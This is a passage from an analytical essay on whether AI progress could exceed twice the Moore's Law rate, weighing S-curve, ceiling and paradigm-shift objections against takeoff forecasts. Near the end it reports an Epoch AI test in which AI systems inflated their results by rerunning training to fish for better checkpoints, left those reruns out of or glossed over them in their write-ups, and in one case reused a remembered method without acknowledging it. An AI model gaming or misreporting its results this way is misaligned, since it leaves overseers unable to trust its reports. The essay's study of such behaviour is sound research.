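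time to midpoint = log(K/A₀ − 1) / g

Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level. Growth of 152 percent a year corresponds to g = 0.924, and the natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21, so the curve reaches its midpoint after about 10 years (9.21 / 0.924). If g is ten times as large, it reaches the midpoint after about one year.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Time if growth starts at 152% a year | Yearly growth rate by then | Time if g is ten times as large |
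|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (start) | 0 | 152% | 0 |
| 1% | 5 years | 150% | 6 months |
| 10% | 7.6 years | 130% | 9 months |
| 50% | 10 years | 59% | 12 months |
| 90% | 12.3 years | 10% | 15 months |
| 99% | 14.9 years | 1% | 18 months |

Both curves end at the same level. On the faster one, growth doesn't slow to 152 percent a year until the curve reaches 90 percent of the ceiling. A ceiling therefore limits total growth but not how quickly it happens. It also limits the long-run average, since a quantity that can only grow 10,000-fold can't average more than about 151 percent a year over a decade. But nearly all of that growth could happen in the first 15 months.

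The falling growth rate does not support the bound. If percentage growth is highest at the start and g stays fixed, today's rate is an upper limit on all later ones. But the dispute over premise 3 is about whether AI researchers would raise g. And with g fixed, the limit would be today's rate, which is about 4x a year even without rising spending, already above the bound.

### Why early data don't show the bend

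After five years at the bound's rate, an exponential has grown 101.6-fold, and an S-curve with the same g and a ceiling of 10,000 has grown 100.6-fold. That 1 percent difference is far smaller than the error in any measure of AI progress, even though the S-curve is about to level off. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its time horizons, because when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in them can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

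Population forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In the early twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US population from 1790 to 1910. The curve matched the data very well and put the ceiling at about 200 million, which the country passed in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* Pearl later estimated a world ceiling of 2 billion, which the population had passed by 1930.

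A logistic curve can even predict well for a long time without giving a good estimate of the ceiling. The Mathematical Association of America notes that Verhulst's 1840 forecast of the US population in 1940 was within 1 percent. Yet his estimates of the ceiling were no better than Pearl's.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster made the opposite mistake in 1960. He and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that had no ceiling and whose growth rate kept rising. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Within a few years of the forecast, the population's actual percentage growth rate had begun a long decline.

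*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) suggests plotting the percentage growth rate against population size, as a better check than fitting a curve to the totals. Logistic growth then appears as a downward-sloping line. The world's line sloped upwards for about 12,000 years, including the years when Pearl was predicting a ceiling, and turned down in the mid-1960s. The paper links the turn to falling child mortality, new methods of birth control, and women's education and work. Nobody could have found those causes in the earlier population figures, and none of them is a physical limit. AI progress could likewise slow because investors stop paying or governments intervene, long before it reaches any technical ceiling.

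### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been below five hours.

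AI systems soon passed it. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which basic language ability and reasoning follow separate S-curves that are multiplied together. That model stayed close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then flattened. In November METR found that exponential growth had continued on tasks with checkable answers.

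Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison between the S-curve and the exponential was unfair. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, but they had chosen it to minimise that error, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so that a doubling counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues offered the plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a firm forecast.

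*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts this paper at the top of a list of forecasts that called the bend in an S-curve too early. ("Sigmoid" is another word for S-curve.) For years, energy forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and the United Nations predicted the same for falling birth rates. Alexander argues that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, this rule gives a median forecast of another seven years, with a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years and about a 41 percent chance that it lasts another ten.

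The rule is a reasonable starting point, but knowing the cause is much better. By this rule, Moore's Law would last another sixty years, although growth in transistor counts is already slowing. Alexander accepts this and asks people who predict a plateau to explain what will cause it.

### Newman's prediction

The software engineer Steve Newman proposed some reasons why AI's self-improvement might level off in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). A feedback loop keeps growing only if each round returns more than went into it. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3 percent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year and takes more than 16 years to recover the money, so its savings can't pay for ever-faster research. Newman thinks AI could face the same problem near the level of the best human researchers. Improvements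 would be harder to find, chips would be too scarce to test every idea, and AI would have little left to learn from text written by people.

He predicted that generative AI would flatten out "at something well short of superhuman AGI", meaning AI that surpasses people at intellectual work in general. He expected rapid growth to resume only when developers added abilities such as memory and iterative exploration, which might require moving beyond language models.

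The curve has not flattened yet. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, the leading model when Newman wrote, a time horizon of 4 minutes. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 170 times as long. Developers trained language models to explore a problem step by step by reasoning in writing, without replacing the basic technology. Newman could imagine progress doubling for several years once AI matched elite researchers. METR's assessment suggests that progress has already roughly doubled at Anthropic while people still direct the work. The prediction could still come true, because AI remains worse than people at some important parts of research, such as designing useful evaluations.

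Newman also listed signs of whether a takeoff was coming, and most now suggest that one is. At Anthropic, AI has moved from routine coding to handling about a quarter of research and development largely on its own. Running a model of a given ability costs far less each year, and developers rely less on human-written data where a computer can check the answers. However, research spending is still rising exponentially, which Newman counted as evidence against a takeoff because progress that depends on ever-larger budgets will slow when the budgets stop growing.

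An OpenAI employee replied to the essay that AI able to do the staff's work would speed up research about tenfold at first, and then a hundredfold or more as it improved. The employee added that a ceiling at the level of the best humans would hardly matter, because a million copies of an AI that matched the best person in every field, each thinking 100 times as fast, would be a superintelligence for practical purposes. This is a strong reply as far as the bound is concerned, because effective research capacity depends on the number of copies and their speed as well as their intelligence. Newman answered that he had claimed only that the feedback might fade.

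### "Exponential AI takeoff is a myth"

A bolder essay from the same year, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, argues that AI will level off at the limits of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, names five obstacles: computing power, algorithms, data, the slow pace of experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. The author argues that any one of them would stop exponential growth, and expects AI to end up something like a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

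The most specific argument is that models need exponentially more data for each equal step of improvement, and developers were already using much of the best text. Faster chips and better algorithms would then make models cheaper but not better. AI could not generate the missing knowledge through simulation, because a simulation contains only what its designers already know. Go programs could learn by playing against themselves because the simulated game is the same as the real one, but a robot trained in simulation often fails in a real room.

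Progress since then has weakened this part of the essay's argument. Replying to commenters, the author cited an Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out the following year, but models kept getting better as well as cheaper. Mathematics and programming turned out to be more like Go than the essay allowed, because a computer can check answers without physical experiments. The argument holds up better for fields such as drug development, where tests on patients take years.

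The essay supports its claim about algorithms with the history of sorting. Programmers went from the slow bubble sort in 1956 to the much faster quicksort in 1959, and gains since then have been small. Commenters objected that people learn from far less data than language models do, which means that much better learning algorithms must be possible. They also argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible design, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The author agreed that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the five but maintained that AI would still have to gather new knowledge slowly. One commenter who expected an S-curve thought it would level off far above human ability.

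### Limits on computing and data

Physical limits on computing are a long way off. Davidson roughly estimates that the human brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule of energy, slightly more than the best chips. Conventional computers have to erase information as they work, and erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At that limit, a computer could perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, or 600,000 times as many as the brain. Chips whose efficiency doubled every 18 months would take about 29 years to improve that much. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle be even more efficient.

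Chipmakers could run out of affordable ways to shrink transistors long before they reach Landauer's limit. The *Myth* essay cited forecasts that Moore's Law would end around 2025. Growth in transistor counts has slowed since, but computing power per dollar has kept improving at about its old pace.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for data. Davidson called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of his own model and of most work on the intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to find new sources, build practice environments and write their own examples, and no new source would be as easy to use as the internet. But the internet is poor training material for most jobs, so material written to teach a particular skill might work much better.

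### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought contains the most detailed estimate of the ceiling on software improvement. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns a profession. They assume that the first AI able to take over all AI research will need about 10^28 operations of training. That AI would therefore learn one ten-thousandth as efficiently as a person, leaving 4 orders of magnitude of improvement before it matches human learning. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

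They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than a person's:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training on much more data for the size of the network | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Going beyond the natural variation in human ability | 3x to 10x |
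| Better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3x to 10x |
| All combined | about 7,000x to 90 trillion x |

The large range in the first row comes from a comparison with language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, its nearest equivalent to parameters, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. A brain that could study for thousands of years might therefore make much better use of its size, though brains may not follow the same rule as language models.

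Multiplying the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

Reaching this ceiling would take 15 to 40 years at the bound's rate, so the ceiling would hardly affect a forecast for the next decade. At ten times that rate, reaching it would take 18 months to four years.

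In their simulation, growth also starts to slow well before software reaches the ceiling. They assume that r, the returns to research, falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case r starts at 1.2, so it drops to 1 after one sixth of the doublings, and progress then stops accelerating. A logistic curve would hardly have slowed by that point. But progress in the median case starts so fast that software would still be doubling more often than every nine months after more than half of the doublings to the ceiling.

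### The dispute over the estimate

Most of the numbers in the table are guesses. Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements, asked how large they might be, and had others review the answers. One critic asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3,000,000x, since known physical limits rule out almost nothing in that range. Davidson replied that the learning algorithms row covered every improvement nobody had thought of, and agreed that it was especially poorly grounded. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulation.

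Past experience does little to settle the question. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI could confirm for a fixed level of performance was about 2 orders of magnitude, far below even the low end of the estimate. But a commenter pointed out that this gain is in reaching an old level of performance with less computation, and there may be more room to reach a higher level with the same computation. The commenter also noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so very large improvements sometimes happen.

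Davidson tested how much the ceiling matters by raising the top of the range for improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from roughly 15 percent to roughly 25 percent. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, because software would improve that much long before the ceiling slowed it down.

The objection would be stronger if the ceiling were much lower. Erdil and Barnett, sceptics whom Forethought cites, doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement. But if software had been improving 3x a year and AI researchers made that progress eight times as fast, it would improve tenfold in about three months, whereas at the bound's rate that would take two and a half years.

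## The paradigm-shift objection

An S-curve describes the limits of one approach. When engineers have nearly exhausted that approach, they may find another, and growth can continue past the old limit. Forecasters call this a paradigm shift, and two very different objections go by that name.

The stall objection is that steady growth needs a new approach each time the old one stops producing gains, and nothing guarantees that anyone will find one. AI might then fail to sustain even twice the Moore's Law rate. This is a problem for forecasts that treat the bound as the expected rate, but not for the bound itself. The jump objection is that a new approach can bring gains that no earlier trend would have allowed, so past growth can't establish twice the Moore's Law rate, or any other rate, as an upper bound.

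### Kurzweil's five technologies

Ray Kurzweil thinks that new approaches arrive reliably. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 "famous" calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in succession: mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the last of these, but the growth began long before integrated circuits. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil explained that engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, a different kind of device, then replaced them.

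Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and another technology to replace it. He also thought computing power per dollar was growing at an increasing rate. On his chart, it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

The acceleration has not continued, at least for AI chips. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 21 months from 2016 to 2025, close to the pace Kurzweil gives for the 1950s.

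Another possible criticism of his chart is that he chose the series in hindsight. A machine may be famous because it was unusually good for its price, and a list of famous machines leaves out the technologies that failed. Yudkowsky (2021) makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts in general in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that someone looking back can search a thousand trends for one that stayed on course, but nobody could have said beforehand which one would.

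The selection matters because the chart contains only four handovers from one technology to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone with no other information, gives a chance of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent, that the next handover will succeed too. But the rule assumes that nobody picked the series because its handovers succeeded. Other technologies have stalled. Airlines switched from propellers to jets in the 1950s, and today's airliners still cruise at about the speed of the 1958 Boeing 707. Concorde flew twice as fast but was too expensive to replace them.

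### Kurzweil's answer about AI researchers

Kurzweil's forecast for the years after human-level AI implies growth at almost exactly twice the Moore's Law rate. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023 and be ten billion times as powerful in 2049. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every 9.4 months, from hardware alone.

At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked why Moore's Law would stay on course once AI systems were thinking thousands of times faster than people and could spend thousands of subjective years working on new chips. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep it on course. On this view, chips become so much harder to improve that the industry will need all the extra labour to maintain the trend.

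This answer is a version of premise 3. It requires the work to get harder just fast enough to cancel the growth in AI labour, which would be a coincidence. The chip industry's record makes that unlikely. If r, the returns to research, stayed near its historical value of about 5, doubling research effort every four years would be enough to sustain Kurzweil's pace. If AI labour grew any faster, chips would improve faster than he forecast. Even if r were 3, doubling research effort every 28 months would be enough to keep to his forecast.

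### When clock speeds stopped rising

Processor clock speeds are a good example for the stall objection. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 740 kilohertz, and its fastest Pentium 4, in 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed had doubled about every 32 months. At that pace, processors would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached only about 6 gigahertz.

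The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly:

power = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers made a transistor 30 percent narrower, they could lower C and V by 30 percent and raise f by about 40 percent. Each transistor then used half as much power. Twice as many fitted into the same area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

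By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and raising clock speeds at the previous rate would have doubled the heat per square millimetre every generation. So manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

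Kurzweil could count this as another successful handover, since computing power per dollar kept growing. But the new approach helped only with work that could be divided among many processors. Programs that had to run one step at a time stopped getting much faster, and no later technology has restored the old trend for them. Luckily for AI, training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which is easy to divide, and graphics chips built for video games turned out to be good at it.

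The same problem could affect a takeoff. More chips can run more AI researchers without making each one think faster. In Davidson and Houlden's model, faster thinking speeds up software progress more than a matching increase in the number of researchers. If thinking speed stalled as clock speeds did, AI labour could keep growing at the capped rate while research sped up much less.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

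Yudkowsky's main target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when a developer could afford it. The forecast assumed that the computation needed for a fixed task would fall smoothly, halving every two to three years.

Yudkowsky objected that developers would not reach human-level AI by following the same method more efficiently. They would find a different method that used computing power in a different way. He tested the smooth trend on the past:

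- It implies that, without the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or anything else invented after 2017, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the computation.
- It implies that a program using only the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo.

He found both implausible. In 2006, researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

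The usual reply is that the efficiency trend already includes paradigm shifts. Scott Alexander made this argument in a 2022 essay, excerpted on the Astral Codex Ten archive's *Moore's Law* page. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so a better method only reduces the computation needed. In principle, every discovery shows up as a gain in efficiency.

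A past average does include paradigm shifts, but only those that happened during the period measured. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that training efficiency improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The study started from AlexNet, the program whose success set off the deep-learning boom, so it left out the biggest shift in the field's recent history.

Efficiency gains are also hard to measure when the old method can't do the task at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested that each algorithm has a range of computing power beyond which adding more achieves little. A new algorithm may be only slightly better within the old algorithm's range and matter mainly because it keeps improving beyond it. A study that compares the two on an easy task will then find only a small gain, even if the new algorithm eventually makes much more possible.

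Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy offered another defense of Cotra's forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that a new paradigm could only bring human-level AI sooner, because the known route would remain available. The forecast therefore works as a soft upper limit on how long human-level AI will take. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm was likely to take over soon, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He thought the more frequent shifts before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress.

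This defence may work for Cotra's forecast, but it doesn't support the doubled Moore's Law bound. Karnofsky treats the trend as a minimum pace that a discovery could exceed, so his argument gives no reason to treat it as a maximum.

### How large a jump would have to be

Suppose effective compute normally grows at the Moore's Law rate of 1.59x a year, and one discovery adds a sudden gain on top. The bound allows growth of 2.52x a year, so the gain would have to be more than about 1.6x to exceed the bound over one year, 10x to exceed it over five years, and 100x to exceed it over ten.

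The best-known example of a jump in an older technology is the *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858. The archive's *Moore's Law* page, citing a history of ship sizes by the forecasting group AI Impacts, says that the longest ships passed 100 metres in about 1843 and that the *Great Eastern* reached 200 metres. Nobody launched a longer ship until 1899. A forecaster in 1860 who took the *Great Eastern* as the new trend would have been badly wrong, and so would one in 1850 who assumed that no ship could be so far ahead of the others. But a single example that is famous for being exceptional can't show how often jumps happen.

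Steven Byrnes gives the most extreme version of the jump objection for AI in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes expects a future paradigm, different from today's language models, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A laboratory with a capacity of 4,000 researcher-equivalents could do 30 person-years of work in about three days if it could divide the work perfectly. This would not require the laboratory's capacity to grow or AI to improve itself, so even a correct limit on capacity would not protect against such a jump.

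Byrnes acknowledges that this view is unusual. Language models have needed far more research than that, and the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. The estimate depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built, so growth data can't confirm it or rule it out.

### How much came from a few discoveries

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Since 1967, the gaps between landmarks have shrunk from 43 years to 7, then 5, then 2. The list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, so this apparent acceleration may not be real. Recent steps seem important to people who have just lived through them, and a list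 written in 2050 might leave some of them out.

Alexander, the essay's author, uses the list to ask how different a new paradigm would have to be from the current one. Today's models build on most of the same advances as much weaker ones, so a successor might branch off from a recent advance and take far less time to develop than deep learning did.

Efficiency data suggest that some kinds of discovery matter much more than others. The lowest estimate Tadepalli uses for improvements that work equally well on small and large models is about 9 percent a year, while the standard estimate for all improvements is 3x a year. If both are right, the first kind accounts for less than a tenth of the doublings in efficiency, and the rest came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the model, as we would expect if the commenter is right.

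If most of the gains depend on building larger models, software efficiency will improve more slowly once spending stops growing, and it might then fit within premise 2. Some of the easiest gains are also gone, because developers can make them only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. But another discovery that let models make good use of far more computing power could bring a similar burst of progress.

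Most discoveries are much smaller. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) counts Muon, a training method from October 2024, among the contest's deep contributions. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, making training 1.26 times as fast, which is only six months of progress at the Moore's Law rate.

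### Reasoning models as a test

The most recent candidate for a paradigm shift is the move to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's time horizons for leading models, and combining these with the models' release dates gives a rough measure of the change.

| Period | Rise in time horizon | Time taken | Doubling time |
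|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 40 minutes to about 6 hours | 12 months | 3.8 months |

By this measure, the pace rose by about two thirds. METR's fitted trends suggest a larger change, with the pace since 2024 about 2.2 times the pace since 2019. The acceleration is easy to miss in the yearly figures. The best time horizon rose 8-fold from 2022 to 2023, 10-fold the next year and 9-fold the year after, but the models in the list came out at different times of year.

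Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls this one of only two kinks in the history of AI; the other came around 2010, when training computation began growing faster. Alexander thinks this kink was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He says progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

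Yudkowsky had guessed that the GPT design, trained with the methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have gone much further, but they needed reinforcement learning to do it. This supports Yudkowsky if reinforcement learning counts as a new paradigm, and Cotra if it counts as ordinary algorithmic progress.

Whether this change counts as a paradigm shift doesn't matter for the bound. If software efficiency had been doubling every 18 months and a change like this made it improve two thirds faster, it would then double every 10.8 months. With hardware still doubling every 18 months, effective compute would double every 6.8 months, which breaks the bound. The true effect on research may have been smaller, because the time horizon doesn't measure effective compute and reinforcement learning helps most on the kind of checkable tasks that METR uses. But even a modest speedup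 would break the bound if software is already improving as fast as premise 2 allows.

Cotra's forecast also shows that a smooth trend can mislead without a paradigm shift. She expected algorithms to improve about 30 percent a year, but they improved about 200 percent. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of data. He says AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it, while measured progress can be ten times as fast on harder tasks.

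### Whether AI can find new approaches

Premise 3 would be more plausible if AI could exploit existing paradigms but not invent new ones. Suppose that people take two years to find a new approach and five more to get most of the gains from it. If AI did the later work ten times as fast, the whole cycle would take two and a half years instead of seven, and progress would be 2.8 times as fast. Software that had been improving at the Moore's Law rate would still exceed the bound. But if finding the approach took half of the cycle, the rate of progress could at most double, no matter how much AI sped up the rest.

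Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports the company's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes a larger role for people. In some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

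In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent. They asked two AI systems to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

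OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. However, its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both systems also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. If people have to check every result carefully enough to catch this, AI saves them much less work.

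Implementing the idea was also difficult. Two newer systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

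This is one task, and the comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, because SDPO is a method that worked and nobody counted the human projects that used as much computing time and produced nothing. But SDPO refines current training methods and is a far smaller advance than the transformer or deep learning, so a system that can't match it is probably some way from inventing a new paradigm. The test is also hard to repeat, because a new model's training data may already describe the invention it is supposed to make. Owen and Bye plan to run the test with other inventions, and they think recent systems did far better than those of a year earlier would have.
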